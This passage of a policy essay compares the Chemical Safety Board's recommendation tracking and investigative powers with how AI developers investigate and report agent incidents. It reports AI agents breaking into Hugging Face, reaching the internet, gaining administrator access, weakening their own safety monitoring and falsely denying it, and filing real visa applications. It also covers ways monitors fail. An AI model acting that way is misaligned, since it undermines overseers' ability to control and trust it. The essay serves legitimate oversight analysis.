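Board members vote on each recommendation, and the chair then writes to the recipient asking for a plan, a timetable and a contact person. Staff check on progress at least once a year. If the recipient hasn't replied after 270 days, staff propose that the board mark the response unacceptable. Most recipients should finish within three to five years, but regulators and legislatures may get longer. If a hazard is imminent, the board can issue an urgent recommendation before the investigation is over, with a target of six months.

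To show that it has acted, a recipient sends evidence such as a new policy, photographs or an outside audit. Staff assess the evidence and the board votes on a new status. The CSB's *FAQ Categories* page lists nine:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Awaiting Response or Evaluation | The recipient has not given a real answer, or the CSB has not finished judging it |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans adequate action and has given a timetable |
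| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or has not replied, but the CSB still hopes to persuade it |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the CSB asked |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternative Action | The recipient met the aims in another way |
| Closed – Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the CSB asked |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The CSB has given up on persuading the recipient |
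| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the request, for example because the plant shut |
| Closed – Reconsidered or Superseded | The CSB accepted an objection or issued a better recommendation |

Publicity is the only penalty for a bad status, but it can work. A dust explosion at Didion Milling killed five workers in 2017, and the CSB later sent the company nine recommendations. In August 2025 the board publicly criticized Didion for taking no action, as Coyle (2025) reports in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*. The status of all nine changed from "unacceptable" on September 1 to "acceptable" a week later. By the CSB's *June Public Meeting* (2026), Didion had completed seven of them.

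### What "closed" proves

By late September 2026 the CSB had issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932, or 88 percent, according to its *Board Votes* page. The share closed was 63 percent in December 2010, when 218 of 588 recommendations were still open, and the EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Improve Its Recommendations Process* (2012) found that the board did not consistently meet its own timeliness goals.

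A recommendation can close without anyone carrying it out, so the 88 percent is not a success rate. In January 2017, the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* page showed 599 closed recommendations, of which 523 had ended in acceptable action of some kind. That was 87 percent of the closed recommendations but only 66 percent of all those issued. The results were worse for a later batch. The CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers 156 recommendations that the board closed in the five years to September 2019, and recipients had not implemented 45 of them, or 29 percent.

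For that report, staff also checked whether completed changes had lasted. They wrote to only nine recipients, about 22 recommendations, because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to survey ten or more members of the public. Chevron, which had received four of the recommendations, declined to take part. The other recipients said 15 of the remaining 18 were still in effect, and at least one of the other three had lapsed only because the factory had closed. Staff separately confirmed that completed changes to regulations and industry standards remained in force.

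This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small, staff chose it deliberately, and the recipients were reporting on themselves. The status "Closed – Acceptable Action" is good evidence that a recipient once did what the board asked, but it doesn't show whether the change prevents accidents.

### Texas City: from three years to never

The CSB made 26 recommendations to nine organizations after the Texas City explosion. By March 2025 the recipients had acted on 25 of them to the board's satisfaction, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Some recommendations took much longer than others to complete.

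| Request | Recipient | Result | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep occupied trailers away from hazardous areas | American Petroleum Institute (API) | New standard for portable buildings | March 2008 |
| Inspect refineries for hazards such as open blowdown stacks | OSHA | National inspection program | March 2015 |
| Limit working hours to prevent fatigue | API and the United Steelworkers union | Standard, later strengthened | January 2021 |
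| Create indicators of process safety | API | Standard published in 2010 | October 2022 |
| Require safety reviews of staff cuts, budget cuts and reorganizations | OSHA | No such rule | Open in March 2025 |

The trailer standard came first. Companies that follow it keep light wooden trailers out of hazardous areas and limit the number of nonessential people nearby. The recommendation was probably easy to accept because the changes were cheap and the explosion had made the danger obvious.

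API took almost 14 years to produce a fatigue standard that satisfied the CSB. In 2013 the board's staff proposed rating the first edition unacceptable, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB May Judge API Fatigue Guideline Insufficient* (2013). In the second edition, API changed several "should" statements to "shall" and made it harder to approve the riskiest exceptions to the limits on working hours. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that the board then closed the request. The standard is voluntary, however, so even its "shall" statements bind only companies that adopt it.

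API published its standard for safety indicators in April 2010, three years after the CSB requested it. The standard has two tiers of indicators for public reporting and two for a plant's own use. The CSB had also wanted scientists, regulators and environmental groups on the drafting committee, but API invited broad participation and didn't get it. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that the board accepted the standard as an alternative in 2022. That date is misleading, because refineries had been able to use the standard since 2010.

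OSHA has not acted on the request about organizational changes. BP had cut budgets and staff at Texas City without formally reviewing the effect on safety, and the CSB concluded that such reviews would have made the explosion less likely. This recommendation addressed causes in the upper rows of the AcciMap, unlike the standards on trailers and working hours. Carrying it out also required a regulator to change a rule.

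### Reactive chemicals: 24 years of asking

Some chemicals become dangerous only when they mix with something else, heat up or break down. In 2002 the CSB published a study of these reactive hazards, which found 167 serious US accidents between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that OSHA's and the EPA's rules did not cover, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. OSHA's process safety rule applies to a list of chemicals, and the board found that the rule dealt only with substances that are highly reactive by themselves.

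The CSB asked both regulators to widen their rules and improve their data. It also sent two recommendations to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, the industry body, which had completed both by June 2004. The CSB rated the Center's work as exceeding what it had asked for.

Congress had given OSHA 180 days to respond to the board. OSHA missed that deadline, as EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* reported, and had already dropped a revision of the rule from its agenda in 2001. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reported that OSHA's head, John Henshaw, preferred to give companies guidance and rely on a general legal duty to keep workplaces safe. In February 2004 the board rated OSHA's response unacceptable, a rating it had never given before, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives "Unacceptable"*.

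OSHA had also refused to collect the data. The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, replied that the board wanted OSHA to track only accidents that OSHA already investigated or required companies to investigate, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*. OSHA began collecting the data in 2014, and the board closed that request in October 2021, 19 years after making it.

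Neither regulator has widened its rule as the CSB asked. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a Givaudan caramel coloring factory in Louisville, Kentucky. A vent valve had stuck shut, and a sugar ingredient overheated and broke down, releasing gas. The relief system would have had to be about four times larger to handle the gas, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026). Two workers died when the control room, 40 feet away, collapsed on them. A vessel had exploded at the same site in 2003, killing one worker.

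Neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process safety rules covered the plant, so neither regulator required it to analyze its hazards. In May 2026 the CSB repeated its requests to both agencies. A wider rule might have led someone to test the sugar and install a bigger relief system, but would not have guaranteed it. OSHA's rule did cover the Texas City refinery.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed scaling back the accident-prevention rules it had expanded in 2024. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said in August that a final rule was due later that year.

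### The hierarchy of controls

A recommendation can be specific, and its recipient can carry it out fully, and it can still be a weak one. Safety engineers rank remedies in a "hierarchy of controls," from the most reliable to the least:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Replace it with something less dangerous.
3. Add an engineered control, such as an automatic cutoff.
4. Add an administrative control, such as a procedure, training or a warning sign.
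5. Give people protective equipment.

As with barriers, the remedies near the top depend least on what people do. At Texas City, moving the trailers would have protected the contractors whatever the control room did, but a better startup procedure would have helped only if the crew followed it.

The CSB applied this ranking in September 2026, when it reported on the furnace explosion at Shell's Monaca plant. It asked Shell to find every potentially serious danger at the unit that the company controlled only with procedures, and to add a safer design or an engineered control for each, according to the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. In another case, workers can mistakenly remove the part that holds in the pressure on some valves. The board asked a trade group to recommend marking that part on existing valves and designing new valves so that the mistake is impossible. Marking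 the part with paint is a weaker remedy than redesigning the valve, but a plant can do it on thousands of valves it already owns.

Eliminating a hazard can also move it somewhere else. A plant that stores less of a toxic chemical may need more deliveries by truck, so companies have to compare alternatives before choosing one. The EPA's 2024 rule required some plants to do this, and the agency's new proposal would remove much of that requirement, according to JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements as Key Questions*.

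### Do recommendations reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown how much the CSB's recommendations improve safety. The CSB measures its own performance by counting outputs such as deployments, finished reports and video views. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress used as the model for the CSB, did no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations either, according to a 2008 copy of its *Status Definitions* page.

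The main obstacle is a lack of data. The CSB says in its follow-up report that it would need to know how often accidents happened before and after a change. For most of its history it relied on news reports, which are often inaccurate and miss many accidents. Companies have had to report serious releases to it only since March 2020. They had reported 651 by the end of May 2026, but there are no comparable figures for earlier years.

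The EPA has a longer series of accident counts. JD Supra reports that accidents reportable under the EPA's program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a drop of 45 percent. The agency cites this drop as evidence that its rules were working before it expanded them in 2024. The rules may have helped, but industry standards, new equipment and CSB reports could also have contributed, and there is no group of similar plants outside the rules for comparison.

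Disasters are also too rare for simple counting to show whether a standard works. Suppose an industry averages two disasters a decade, and a new standard halves that rate. The next decade would still have about a 26 percent chance of two or more disasters, which would make the standard look useless. If the standard had no effect, the decade would have about a 41 percent chance of one disaster or none, which would make the standard look successful.

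How a remedy works is sometimes better evidence of its effectiveness than the statistics are. Once trailers are removed from an area, an explosion there can't crush people inside them, so an inspector who finds the area empty has learned most of what matters. A fatigue standard is harder to judge, because somebody has to find out whether workers sleep more and make fewer mistakes. Remedies near the top of the hierarchy are therefore usually easier to verify as well as more reliable.

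### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI published its plan of action in August 2026, as part of its technical report on the intrusion. It has four parts:

- *Containment.* OpenAI is moving high-risk agents into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls. These agents may not reach the internet, even through another service, except for a service that supplies cached content for specific tasks.
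- *Monitoring.* Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to cover every use of a model with access to tools. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff get an urgent alert and can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- *Training.* OpenAI is adding examples of safe behavior, penalizing misaligned behavior during reinforcement learning, and setting thresholds at which it will step in during training.
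- *Incident response.* The company is defining which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart an activity.

The CSB's standards expose several gaps. An outsider can't tell who is responsible for most of these measures or when they should be finished.

| Part | Owner | Deadline | Test | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | None named | None | OpenAI's models attack the controls | CrowdStrike, a security company, advised on improvements |
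| Monitoring | Security and research staff answer alerts | Response times, but no completion date | OpenAI checked whether it would have caught the July intrusion | None described |
| Training | None named | None | Evaluations and audits, with no published pass mark | None described |
| Incident response | OpenAI still has to assign roles | None | None described | None described |

A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversees the work. The committee is a check on the managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Investigators from METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved and did not assess the repairs.

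OpenAI lists many of the measures under the heading "Changes made," but describes several as still in development, including the tool for halting tests across the company. The CSB would not normally rate such a response acceptable without a written timetable. Some missing details are understandable, since OpenAI can't fully describe its defenses without helping an attacker, but it could publish a completion date without that risk.

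The strongest measures, as ranked by the hierarchy, were ones OpenAI had already taken. It eliminated two causes of the intrusion by removing the shared software service and no longer using the research model. OpenAI also names impossible tasks as a cause, but it did not eliminate them, and the plan contains no commitment to screen tests for them. Screening would not be simple, because researchers can't always tell whether a hard task has a solution, but they could withhold long budgets from tasks that no model has solved.

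### After the plan

On September 20, less than four weeks after it published the plan, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed both on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Containment had evidently not worked, at least for this model. Because the plan had no completion dates, readers can't tell whether the new controls failed or had not yet reached that part of the company, and so whether they need to be redesigned or just finished. OpenAI responded much better than in June, when on-call staff let the run continue. This time it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days.

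The monitoring part of the plan also had a setback. On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI had written in August that safety controls must be independent of one another, and a monitor that an agent can weaken is not an independent barrier.

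By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These cases are weaker evidence against the plan, because most happened in May or June, before it existed. Publishing them may even be a sign that the company is searching its records more carefully.

In November OpenAI described stricter controls. Training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, whereas the August plan allowed some research work to fetch live pages case by case. This moves up the hierarchy of controls, from restricting a hazard to removing it. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a time limit that makes the August promise something an outsider could test. OpenAI also agreed to let four outside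 organizations assess its work, within limits.

If everything works as intended, the job would stop about an hour after a serious problem is detected: 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 minutes for them to decide, and 35 seconds to stop the job. In July more than three days passed between the agents' first internet access and the first command they ran on a Hugging Face server, so an hour would have been fast enough.

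The new rule's weak point is that it relies on staff to judge whether an alert is a false positive. Under the rule, the staff who responded on June 27 would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was a false positive. But they could have decided that a hacking test is supposed to involve break-ins and dismissed the alert for that reason. OpenAI could test how staff make this decision with unannounced drills, in which they receive a realistic alert and someone records what they do.

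### Why retraining is an uncertain remedy

Training looks like the best remedy because a model with no tendency to break into other computers would need fewer barriers, just as a plant that stops using a toxic gas needs no gas alarms. Although an inspector can confirm that the gas is gone, nobody can yet confirm that training has removed the tendency.

The model could learn in training to hide the behavior, as happened in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI's plan penalizes misalignment in training but also relies on reading the model's reasoning to detect it. If the penalties affect that reasoning, directly or indirectly, the monitors could detect fewer problems while the behavior continues.

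Those monitors may be becoming less effective anyway. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading the models' reasoning.

Training may also fix the behavior only in similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several remedies on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehavior on one test to about zero even though the training looked quite different from the test. Training can therefore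 improve behavior in situations unlike those it covered, but developers can't assume that it will. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly."

A developer could easily be misled by its own tests of a retrained model. If OpenAI trained a model on replicas of the Hugging Face intrusion, good behavior in another replica would show little about how the model would act in a different kind of task. The technicians' rod test of the drum alarm at Texas City had the same weakness. A fair test needs situations that the trainers did not use.

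Even a successful correction to an AI model may not carry over to the next one. A flare installed at a refinery is still there the following year, but a correction to a model is in its weights, which are replaced when the developer trains a new model from scratch. The developer can reuse the corrected training data and graders, but the new model may respond to them differently, and it may be skilled enough to find ways to cheat that the old one missed.

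A lasting recommendation would therefore have to cover how a company trains and tests its models. One in the CSB's style might ask OpenAI to have an outside team test each new frontier model before it gets access to shared systems, using situations that appear nowhere in its training, and to publish the pass rate. Just as the CSB can close a recommendation about a flare once the flare is built, this one could be closed once the testing program was in place, but the company would have to show good results again for each new model.

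## Who investigates, and with what powers

The CSB can make a company cooperate with an investigation, though it can't make the company follow its recommendations. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not compel cooperation. They saw what OpenAI agreed to show them, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### What the law lets the CSB do

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 give the board its powers, which apply after an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. Investigators who present their credentials and a written notice can enter the site, inspect records and equipment, and take samples. The board can also question witnesses under oath, order companies to answer written questions, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. If a company ignores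 a subpoena, the Justice Department has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

The same law required the board to write a rule making companies report accidents. The board did so only after a federal judge ordered it to in 2019. It issued the rule, which set the eight-hour deadline, in 2020. The EPA, not the board, penalizes companies that fail to report.

No other federal agency can demand to review the board's report, and nobody can challenge it in court. To keep a trade secret out of the report, a company must convince the board that publishing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The company can't use that argument to withhold data about the chemical release itself.

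The law also bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A family suing BP could not have shown a jury the CSB's finding that budget cuts helped cause the Texas City explosion. But the family's lawyers could have demanded the same budget documents from BP and questioned the same managers, because the ban doesn't cover the underlying facts.

### Candor and its limits

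The main argument for keeping accident boards separate from enforcement is that an operator who left a valve shut has less reason to hide it from investigators who can't punish anyone. This is plausible but hard to test, because a witness gives a first interview only once, either to investigators who can punish or to investigators who can't.

The protection is also incomplete. The ban covers damages suits but not criminal trials, and the law gives the EPA and the Labor Department access to records the board collects. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA fined BP more than $21 million while the CSB was still investigating. BP later pleaded guilty to a felony and paid a $50 million criminal fine. Any witness with a lawyer would have known that other agencies were also interested in what witnesses told the CSB.

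Companies sometimes dispute the board's authority. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply with some CSB subpoenas, arguing that the accident was outside the board's jurisdiction. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014. The board published the last volumes of its report in 2016.

Another dispute was over the CSB's access to documents about a near miss. In 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of debris close to a tank containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The tank didn't leak, and ExxonMobil withheld documents about it, arguing that the tank had played no part in the accident. The CSB published its report without them in 2017, and an appeals court largely sided with the board in 2019.

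Broad powers are also of limited use to a very small agency. For most of 2020 and all of 2021, the CSB had only one board member, and unfinished investigations piled up. The president nominates the members and can propose closing the board, so its independence depends heavily on Congress.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation on July 29. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The team had seven questions:

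1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI requested the last question, which was useful because the impossible tasks turned out to matter, but nobody added a matching question about the company's decisions. The terms excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents might have done something worse. They also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The team could fill in much of the bottom row of an AcciMap, but little above it.

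OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team could say whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI also gave feedback on drafts, and Wijk and colleagues say they responded with corrections and some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, which they did not see before publication.

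The investigators defend the arrangement because it brought outsiders in early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI planned to have them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators call this an excellent precedent. That view has some support, because they published an explanation of the agents' motive that differs from OpenAI's.

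Critics answer that the company under investigation chose the period, agreed to the questions and controlled the evidence. It could also decline to invite the same investigators again, which gives those who hope to return a reason to be gentle, even if they resist it. The company can still tell the public that outsiders have examined the accident.

The end date shows why control over scope matters. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that this incident was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI has said little about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a step toward agents taking over an AI company. An accident board could have continued investigating past July 13, as the CSB did when it traced the causes at Texas City up to BP's directors.

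The investigators seem to have been fairly free to reach their own conclusions, but not to choose what to investigate. Readers can reasonably trust their account of how the agents cooperated. But the report is not an outside judgment on OpenAI's management, which the team never had permission to examine.

### Outside staff at Anthropic

These terms were better than some earlier ones. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could make one of its downloadable models more dangerous. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, but readers would not have seen the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

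By then, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement for future work, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

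METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, however, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

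Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

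The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't remove its government supervisors. The social ties are also a problem, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR's disclosure of the heavy redactions suggests it is willing to embarrass its host.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own task.

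Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and for anything in training that rewards this. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans to assess the company's monitoring separately. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

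These projects examined training, which the Hugging Face investigation could not do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught that intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But none of the four projects investigates a particular accident.

OpenAI restricts assessors' contact with employees much more tightly than Anthropic does. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal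 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer said that a manager had overruled an alert. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document showed it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The CSB, by contrast, can question a witness under oath and publish what it concludes.

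Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like." OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. That restriction would have severely limited what it could publish about the Hugging Face case, where an unreleased model ran most of the agents. The unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can also hear complaints about access.

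| Investigator | Scope | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSB | The board decides | Sites, records and witnesses, by court order if necessary | The board decides, and can protect trade secrets |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face intrusion | Seven agreed questions and a fixed period | Data that OpenAI supplied and researchers it made available | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
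| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; redactions in agreed categories, but of any non-public information in the November assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine control | Selected models and records; approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on unreleased models |

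Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right, since Transluce says its own terms fall short of that promise. OpenAI could still keep it, and plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

### When a company has to report

An investigation can't begin until someone outside the company knows about the incident. According to a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organization, the public learned of recent AI incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing reporting laws have important gaps.

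California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI. The law's text helps explain why. It counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The CSB requires a report after one death, one serious injury or $1 million in damage.

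The EU requires developers of the most capable models on its market to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the intrusion. But GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation afterward or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

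The European Commission can investigate on its own initiative. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models with the help of outside experts, and fine companies that break the rules. Some of these powers resemble the CSB's, but the power to fine gives companies a reason to be guarded.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed an incident that most of these rules would not cover. During a test, the company had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

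The model crossed from a test into a live government system without permission. The tool it expected was broken, so it looked for another way to finish, which is a cause an investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion would recognize. A law based on injuries or hacking would miss this case, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't break into anything.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. In mid-October it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

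The practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

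Under this definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report by June 27 at the latest, when staff learned that agents were using the shared service as a route into the internal network. An outside agency could then have asked about it 11 days before agents reached the internet again. Companies following the practices would also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and strengthen controls before restarting. But the practices are voluntary, and a company that wrongly dismissed an alert as normal behavior in a hacking test would probably not report it.

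It also matters whether a reporting deadline starts when an incident happens or when the company detects it. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Anthropic may have been fairly prompt counting from detection, but it reported more than two months after the incident. The distinction rarely matters for the CSB's eight-hour rule because companies usually notice an explosion immediately. For AI, a deadline that starts at detection could reward companies for not looking for incidents, so it would have to come with a duty to monitor.

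### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to state and EU rules. Most have a counterpart in chemical safety, and each addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face case exposed.

| Proposal | Chemical counterpart | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | None in the CSB's reporting rule | No rule clearly required a report of the June alert |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The CSB's rule covers startups and maintenance too | The main model was never on the market |
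| Require independent investigations of serious cases | The CSB | OpenAI chose whether to invite outsiders |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Rarely needed, since a plant has an address | Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The CSB can demand records and samples | It is unclear whether the earlier messages survive |
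| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | The ban on using CSB conclusions in damages suits | OpenAI has not published its staff's reasons for continuing |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share lessons | The CSB's tracking of recommendations | OpenAI is the main judge of its own progress |

The proposal on near misses goes further than the CSB's own rule, and Texas City shows why that might be useful. In the years before the 2005 explosion there, vapor clouds escaped without exploding. Even today, a company would not have to report such a release to the CSB.

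Near misses are far more common in AI training than in chemical plants, so a broad reporting rule could produce more reports than the agency can handle. If agents probed their surroundings without permission in 20 of every 10,000 attempts, a million attempts would produce 2,000 reports. A workable rule could require individual reports only for serious cases, such as an agent reaching the internet, and regular totals for the rest. The oil industry's safety indicators work in a similar way.

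Aviation offers a precedent for legally protecting candid reports. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that quickly reports an escaped agent, but not one that knowingly let the agent continue, and it could still allow victims to sue.

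### The board that reviewed cyberattacks

The United States briefly had an accident board for software. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. Government officials and executives from security and technology companies served on it alongside their regular jobs. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. In 2023, the department asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

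The board's best-known report, published in 2024, was about Chinese hackers who read US officials' email using a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them pose as legitimate users. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Although the board couldn't issue subpoenas, its repeated questions got Microsoft to correct a likely explanation for the theft that it had published earlier.

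In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board's. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies and never finished. It was much easier to remove than the CSB because a president had created it by order, whereas the CSB exists by law. Trump has also tried to abolish the CSB, but Congress has kept funding it.

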